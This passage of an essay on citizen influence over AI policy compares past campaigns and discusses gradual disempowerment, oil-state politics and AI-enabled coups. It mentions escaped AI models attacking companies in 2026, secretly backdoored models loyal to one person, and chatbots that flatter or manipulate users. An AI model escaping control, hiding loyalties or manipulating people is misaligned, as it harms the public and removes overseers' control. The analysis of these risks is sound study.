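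The votes weren't binding, and the two governments never agreed to a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for one in 1983, but the Senate rejected it, and President Reagan easily won re-election the next year. Historians disagree about what the movement achieved instead.

Wittner credits the nuclear freeze movement, together with similar movements abroad, with pushing Reagan towards the arms treaties that followed. In April 1982, soon after senators proposed a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan made both statements before Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming Soviet leader, took power in 1985, so Gorbachev's influence can't explain them.

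Others credit American military strength. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes George H. W. Bush's 1992 boast, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd". Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, argues that Reagan's arms build-up continued "unabated" and that the movement had lost its force before the 1984 campaign. He also notes that in 1945 Reagan had belonged to a group that favoured abolishing atomic weapons, so protesters may not have given him the idea. Peterson treats Reagan's 1983 announcement of a missile defence programme as part of the White House's counter-attack on the movement, which would mean that the protests helped to produce a new weapons programme.

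Congress limited part of Reagan's nuclear build-up. In December 1982 it held up money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapons programme. Congress later released the money but capped deployment at 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted.

Knopf's account fits the evidence best. He had joined the protests as a student and wrote his doctoral thesis to find out whether they had made a difference. He concludes that the freeze movement forced Reagan's government to begin arms talks earlier than it intended, but that protesters had little influence over the terms once talks began. A statistical analysis in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek such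 talks.

The AI campaigner Wilson argues in *Effective AI Outreach* that mass movements led to the treaties of 1963 and 1987, and that safe AI will require a movement on a similar scale. Knopf's findings support a more limited hope, that a large movement might get governments to negotiate over AI sooner, though officials would still decide most of an agreement's terms.

### Three Californians and a privacy law

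Campaigners can write a law themselves where a public vote is binding. In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a complete law to the voters. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, used this process with his friend Rick Arney and Mary Stone Ross, a former CIA analyst. Their initiative would have let people find out what data companies held about them and forbid companies to sell it. Mactaggart spent about $3 million, and the campaign collected more than 600,000 signatures when it needed 366,000.

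Supporters of an initiative could withdraw it until the state certified it for the ballot. The deadline was 28 June (California Secretary of State, 2018). A week earlier, the Associated Press (2018) reported that Mactaggart would withdraw his initiative if legislators passed a comparable law in time. They passed one a few hours before the deadline, according to *California passes landmark privacy legislation* (2018) by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

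This is the clearest case of influence among the four, because the campaign announced the exchange before it happened. There were other reasons for a privacy law. In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and in May a strict European privacy law took effect. Both events probably made the initiative more likely to win, but they don't explain why the legislature acted just before its deadline.

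Legislators and companies had good reason to prefer an ordinary law. The law professor Chris Hoofnagle explains in IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* (2018) that changing an initiative after it passes takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The companies mainly objected that the initiative would have let people sue for $1,000 per violation. The new law allowed private lawsuits only over data breaches and left all other enforcement to the state attorney general.

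Ross opposed the deal, but the other two outvoted her. She complained that the law covered the sale of data but not much of the sharing that companies did, and that the campaign had given up the threat that made companies negotiate. In 2020 Mactaggart put a second initiative on the ballot, which extended the law to more kinds of sharing. It passed with 56% of the vote.

Mactaggart had no official position, but he had $3 million. Alexander Oldham, who had worked for his family's small boat-charter business, tried something similar for AI without that kind of money. He used chatbots to help draft two measures that would have created public watchdogs for AI companies, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). The state cleared them for signature-gathering, which typically costs millions of dollars. OpenAI then discovered that his stepsister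 worked for Anthropic and asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate. Oldham said her job was a coincidence and that he had wanted only to raise awareness. He withdrew the measures in February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation", mainly from OpenAI.

Common Sense Media, an established children's advocacy group, got further. It proposed an initiative on AI and children in late 2025, and OpenAI responded with a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that the two agreed in January 2026 on a joint measure, which needed 874,641 signatures. The group dropped its proposal to let people sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Mactaggart had made much the same concession.

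### Molly Russell and Adam Raine

In Britain, Ian Russell helped to shape a law on children's safety online after his daughter Molly died by suicide in November 2017, aged 14. She had seen large amounts of material about self-harm and depression on social media. Russell first spoke publicly about her death in January 2019 and became a leading campaigner for regulation. In 2022 a coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in October 2023, requires platforms to protect children from such material and lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

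Russell's campaign can't have started this process. The government had published an internet safety strategy the month before Molly died, and in May 2018, eight months before her father's first interviews, it promised legislation. Children's charities and other scandals also kept up the pressure.

His influence is easier to see in the details. Molly's family had struggled for years to get data from her accounts. Russell and other bereaved parents, working with the peer Beeban Kidron, asked for a quicker way to obtain a dead child's data. In 2023 ministers agreed to let Ofcom demand it on behalf of coroners. This differs from arms control, where Knopf found that protesters influenced the agenda more than the terms. The parents' request was narrow and required little of the government, and they made it while a bill was already going through Parliament.

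The closest parallel for AI is the case of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Governor Newsom vetoed a strict bill on children's use of chatbots in October 2025 but signed a package of child-safety laws in September 2026. The Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026) reported that Adam's story inspired one of the laws and that his mother, Maria, spoke at a news conference on the package.

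"Adam's Law" requires age checks, parental controls and crisis support. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies are also liable if they don't take reasonable measures to prevent harmful answers, including excessive flattery and emotional manipulation. To meet that duty, a developer may have to change how it trains a model, so the campaign could influence alignment as well as governance. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) adds that the new laws require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

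Companies also shaped the law. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations, and Anthropic obtained an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. OpenAI had begun to negotiate over state laws after trying to stop them. The Raines' story probably helped make a law hard to oppose, but the companies influenced how strict it would be.

### Gun control after Parkland

A terrible harm and sympathetic campaigners may not be enough to change national law. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Surviving students organised March for Our Lives, and well over a million people joined demonstrations across the country the next month. The movement wanted Congress to ban assault weapons and require background checks on all gun sales, but by the end of 2026 Congress had done neither.

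The movement had some successes. Just over three weeks after the shooting, Florida's Republican governor signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts remove guns from dangerous people. In 2022, after further massacres, Congress tightened checks on buyers under 21.

Florida's law is a useful comparison because the same students were campaigning over the same shooting. In Florida, a bill needed only a simple majority in each house, and the legislature's annual session was about to end. In Washington, a bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and there was no deadline. Wider background checks had already failed there in 2013 with 54 votes, although about 90% of Americans supported them.

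Federal AI bills face the same 60-vote obstacle in the Senate as gun control bills. But the US Constitution protects the right to own guns, and many gun owners vote on that issue alone. AI companies have money and lobbyists but no comparable group of voters. AI is also less partisan so far. If that changes, even a large majority may achieve little, as with gun control.

### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners often say that a movement succeeds once 3.5% of the population takes part. That is about 12 million people in the United States or 2.4 million in Britain. The British number is 8,000 times the attendance at PauseAI's London protest in February 2026. The 3.5% figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied campaigns since 1900 to overthrow governments or win territorial independence. In the original data, no campaign failed if its largest event drew at least 3.5% of the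 population.

Chenoweth has since warned that the number describes past cases and doesn't guarantee that future campaigns will succeed. Two campaigns passed it and failed: a revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never got that large.

Even a perfect record would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because so few campaigns reach 3.5%. If the true failure rate were 14%, 20 campaigns that reached it would still all succeed about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). People are also more willing to join a movement that seems to be winning, so a government's weakness may explain both the size of the crowds and the government's fall.

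Another reason the rule is a poor guide to technology policy is that a government can fall when enough soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying it, but a minister who refuses to regulate AI can often wait for the protesters to go home. AI campaigners need legislators to pass a law and a regulator to enforce it for years. Mactaggart got a law with signatures from about 1.6% of Californians, most of whom only signed. The New York rally of 1982 drew about 0.4% of Americans, and the movement behind it still brought arms talks forward.

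Larger protests may not even bring in more members. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial in which 2,573 people each read a news article about a disruptive protest and 649 read none. In the preliminary results, reading an article raised support for environmental policies by 3%, from 47%. It also lowered the share who saw themselves as environmentalists by 5%, from 54%, and had no measurable effect on whether people intended to act.

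### What made a demand hard to refuse

The conditions that seem to help are a harm people can see, a specific demand, somebody with the power to grant it, and a date by which they must decide:

| Campaign | Visible harm | Specific demand | Who could grant it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Radioactive fallout in children's teeth | End nuclear tests | US and Soviet leaders, with the Senate's approval | None |
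| Nuclear freeze | A war that had not happened | Stop building nuclear weapons | US and Soviet leaders | None |
| California privacy | Misuse of Facebook data | A fully drafted law | Voters or the state legislature | 28 June 2018 |
| Online Safety Act | Deaths of named children | Access to a dead child's data | Ministers with a majority | Passage of the bill |
| Federal gun control | School shootings | Background checks and a weapons ban | 60 senators, the House and the president | None |

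Five campaigns can't show how much each condition matters, and other examples might suggest different conditions. But the gun control campaign had a visible harm and specific demands, so those two conditions can't be enough. In the clearest successes, on privacy and access to data, a decision maker could act alone and soon.

Campaigns over children and chatbots meet all four conditions in California. Grieving parents can describe the harm, legislators have drafted bills, and the legislature must finish its work by 31 August in election years. Campaigns about catastrophic risk are weaker. The attacks by escaped AI models in 2026 harmed companies, but most of the danger is a forecast, as nuclear war was for the freeze movement. A law requiring safety tests is a specific demand that one legislature can grant, but a worldwide halt to superintelligence would need the United States and China to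 agree.

Someone choosing an AI campaign to join in January 2027 could ask its organisers which official or legislature can grant their demand, and by when. If they can't name either, the campaign may still help to put AI on the agenda, as Forsberg's did for arms control, but its members shouldn't expect to decide the terms.

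## Whether ordinary people's influence will last

The test-ban campaigners, the freeze movement and the Parkland students all dealt with governments that needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the armed forces. Advanced AI could reduce that need, and some researchers think ordinary people's influence would shrink with it, even if nobody took away their rights. If so, past campaigns are a poor guide to what people will be able to achieve in twenty years.

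### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. It distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting. The other is that institutions can't run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The paper argues that people underestimate how much this dependence matters because no society has ever been without it.

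Their argument about how AI could end the dependence has several steps:

1. Companies serve people because people are their workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does most of the work, people earn less and have less say in what companies produce.
2. Governments need taxes, which gives them a reason to educate people and help them prosper. That reason weakens if most of the money comes from AI.
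3. Governments also need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems in those jobs might not.
4. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so the most destructive ones tended to die out with the communities that held them. AI systems could keep such ideas going without human followers.
5. Competition pushes everyone the same way. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals.

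This could happen without anyone planning it, and at first people might not mind. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the worse case, "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

An obvious remedy is for governments to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it, which would give the state power over them. This is a good reason to protect the payments strongly in law, but not much of a reason to do without them, since people with no wages and no payments would have even less influence.

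The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people have influence mainly because institutions need them. Pensioners rarely work or fight, yet politicians in rich democracies are especially reluctant to offend them, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that today's workers expect to retire, so pensions are partly something workers have bargained for. Oil-rich countries provide a better test, because their governments can fund themselves with little help from most citizens.

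### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that advanced AI will affect governments and companies much as oil affects "rentier states", which live on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on their people. They think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power, by voting or by revolting. Oil weakens the financial reason, and Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken it further because, unlike AI, oil eventually runs out and some people are still needed to extract it.

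Their own examples show how much can depend on the second reason. *The Intelligence Curse* compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. A ruler who fears a revolt has a reason to spend on the public even if he doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and armed drones may make revolts hopeless.

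Norway is the usual counterexample. About 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, and its public investment fund is worth over $300,000 per person, but it remains one of the world's most stable democracies. It had been a democracy with a capable and fairly honest civil service for decades before it found oil.

Research on more countries suggests that Norway isn't a fluke. Ross (2015) reviewed the evidence in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found strong support for the claim that oil helps autocracies survive. No autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, and others find no effect.

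Comparing oil producers with other countries can mislead, because they differ in many ways. In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) therefore examined how each country's politics changed when the world price of its main export changed. Few countries can control that price. They scored politics from −10 (complete autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Price rises had no effect on democracies and almost none on the most secure autocracies, but they made less secure autocracies more autocratic. In Kazakhstan, for example, the score fell from −4 to −6 in 2002, after the price of oil had doubled in three years.

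Not everyone accepts that the curse exists. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had overlooked lasting differences between countries. They used much longer historical records and, in the summary of Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that extracting resources does not make democracy less likely. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s, and that there was a pronounced curse from about 1980.

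The change probably happened because many governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and began to collect money that had gone to foreign companies. This matters for the comparison with AI, because a government can't live on AI revenue it doesn't collect. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a government's money comes from companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and they would expect trouble as government finances came to resemble those of Norway, or of Saudi Arabia, where oil provides 75% of revenue. A high share is a warning sign but doesn't guarantee trouble, since Norway has succeeded with one.

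The research is somewhat encouraging for people in established democracies, but most citizens go on working and paying taxes when the price of oil rises, so these studies can't show what would happen if a government needed hardly any of them. In Caselli and Tesei's own theoretical model, a large enough resource income turns a democracy into an autocracy because holding on to power becomes so valuable. The safest lesson comes from Norway, which had good institutions before it had oil money. People who want the same protection as AI revenue grows would need to settle who collects it and who controls how the government spends it while the sums are still small.

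### When a coup needs fewer people

People could also lose influence suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who seizes power has always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

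Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, then wait for the armed forces to adopt it. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that far surpasses everyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

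A plot that needs more people is more likely to be exposed. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that none of them refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it needs ten, the chance is about 60%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so both figures are probably too low, but the plot with ten people would still be much safer for the plotters.

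This is a forecast, and no known coup has worked this way. Armies still consist mostly of people, and a plotter would have to defeat rivals with capable AI of their own. But a government that automated its army would remove a protection that citizens have had without asking for it. An engineer who inspected the army's systems might then have more influence over a coup than a million voters. Voters would have their best chance of influence earlier, when legislators set the requirements that such systems must meet before the army buys them. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and dividing control of the most capable systems among several people or institutions.

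### How far AI has replaced people so far

AI developers may be the first companies to need fewer of the employees who could restrain them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If this trend continues, threats to resign by Anthropic's researchers may carry less weight than such threats did at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2023.

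The figure should be treated with caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised. AI agents were less impressive in an outside test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave them questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the projects rejected both results.

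In the wider economy, Drago and Laine expect "pyramid replacement". Large firms would first hire fewer junior staff, since this saves money without firing anyone. Over time, AI would take over increasingly senior jobs, until some firms had no human employees. The first stage fits the latest update from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They also found no widespread displacement of workers. Higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring could explain part of the gap, and a drop in junior hiring doesn't have to lead to the later stages.

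Wages may give little warning before people lose their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which pay rises while AI takes over most tasks, because the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks, which makes the people who do them more valuable. Pay then collapses shortly before automation is complete. In that model, good wages in 2026 are no evidence that people will still have bargaining power later. This also makes the theory hard to disprove, since both rising and falling wages can fit it.

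AI could also affect people's influence by changing what they want. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If a government can reliably persuade citizens to support it, elections give them less control over it. The effect may be smaller outside experiments, where people haven't agreed to take part and most voters ignore most political messages. Rival parties can also use the same technology, so some of its effects should cancel out. The danger is greatest where one side controls the chatbots that everyone uses, or can afford far more conversations than its opponents.

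### Votes, property and resistance

The simplest objection to these forecasts is that legal rights don't depend on economic usefulness. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. Someone who owns shares in AI companies, perhaps through a pension fund, can live on the profits without working.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but fear that they would matter less as politicians relied on AI to write and explain laws. Governments can also seize property, and have often done so. Rights therefore need people or institutions to enforce them, but that doesn't mean enforcement will fail. The research on oil suggests that established democracies are good at enforcing them. Property rights offer less protection than the vote, because many people own very little. Those people would have to use their votes to get a share of what AI produces before voting began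 to matter less.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. Beliefs about the future can change it, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička therefore expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. The votes against data centres in 2026 are an early example, because voters acted long before AI had replaced most workers.

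Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They think people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't. This argument is convincing for a company or country acting alone, but less so where a law or treaty binds all the competitors. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance but little evidence that it would succeed. Together, their arguments make it seem unlikely that people's influence will decline smoothly and without opposition, but people could still lose it.

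Slow adoption could give people more time to resist. Drago and Laine list possible causes, including regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that speed, the share would take almost ten years to reach 80%. But new technologies often spread faster once they are common, and a few large firms could automate a lot of work while most small ones automated none. The share of firms using AI is also a poor guide to its use by governments, which could automate surveillance long before the average shop uses AI.

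### AI as an aid to citizens

AI may also make people more influential. In the Harvard Gazette interview *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier gives examples from *Rewiring Democracy*, his book with Nathan Sanders. AI has helped legislators to draft laws with less help from lobbyists, local candidates to run for office, and citizens to get information and find points of agreement. Schneier also mentions a language model that Switzerland released for public use, which shows that people needn't rely entirely on private companies for these tools.

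Schneier describes AI as a technology that increases the power of whoever uses it, whether citizens or autocrats, and he wants strong regulation to spread the benefits. Companies can usually afford more AI than citizens can.

Citizens will probably gain the most from AI where a lack of knowledge was holding them back. Chatbots helped Alexander Oldham draft two ballot measures, but AI did little to reduce the cost of collecting signatures. Sending more letters to legislators may achieve nothing if their offices discount them because they are easy to write. AI may help more with understanding a bill. A resident could give a chatbot the text of a 60-page AI bill, ask which sections would change what companies must do, and check the answers against the text. After perhaps an evening's work, the resident could ask a legislator about a particular clause. A company with a legal department gains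 less from the same tool because it already had people to read the bill.

### Whether to act now or later

If people's influence is shrinking, acting early is worth more. But an incident involving AI could make the public and legislators pay more attention, and then the same action might achieve more later. Suppose that influence falls by a share *d* over the next year, that an incident has a chance *p* of happening in that time, and that an action would be *k* times as effective after it. Compared with acting now, the expected effect of waiting a year is:

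(1 − *d*) × (1 + *p* × (*k* − 1))

If there is a 25% chance of an incident that would triple the effect, waiting multiplies the expected effect by 1.5, before accounting for any loss of influence. Waiting is better than acting now if influence falls by 20%, since 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, but worse if it falls by 40%, since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Waiting and acting now are equally good if influence falls by a third.

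Nobody knows the true values, and the formula leaves out some advantages of starting early. A law passed in 2027 protects people for two more years than the same law passed in 2029. Early work can also make later attention more useful. The EU was able to ban AI systems that create intimate images within months of the Grok scandal partly because a law amending the AI Act was already under discussion. Donors can wait more easily than volunteers because money, unlike free time, can be saved for the weeks after an incident.

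An incident could also make things worse. Drago and Laine worry that security threats from AI will lead to calls for central control. Frightened voters might accept emergency powers that leave fewer people in control of AI. In that case, *k* could be below one, or even negative.

The case for acting early is strongest if some decisions will be very hard to reverse. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government might train an AI system to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and keep copies of the original to check that later versions hadn't changed. This would need AI far more reliable than today's, but the system wouldn't grow old or retire as rulers and judges do. The essay estimates that developments this century will settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, though this figure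 is a personal judgement. Even a small chance of permanent rules makes it more important who has influence before anyone adopts them.

People can watch for several signs of which consideration is winning:

| Observation | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of US GDP falls well below 60% | Acting earlier |
| Governments get much more of their revenue from AI companies | Acting earlier |
| Developers stop making concessions when staff threaten to leave | Acting earlier |
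| Armies or police forces replace large numbers of people with AI | Acting earlier |
| After an incident, many more voters name AI as a top problem and legislatures soon pass strict laws | Waiting for such moments |
| AI use spreads, but employment and income-tax revenue hold up | Less urgency |

The evidence so far suggests different answers for different people. Employees of frontier developers have the most reason to act soon, because their employers are automating research quickly and say so. For most other workers and voters, the data on jobs and adoption don't support Rodriguez's suggestion that 2027 could be the last year in which they can make a difference. But the incidents of 2026 give only modest support for waiting. They brought AI much more attention, but by December the main national results in the United States and Britain were a voluntary accord and plans for talks. The bills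 that might have benefited from the attention were ones legislators and campaigners had already begun to write.
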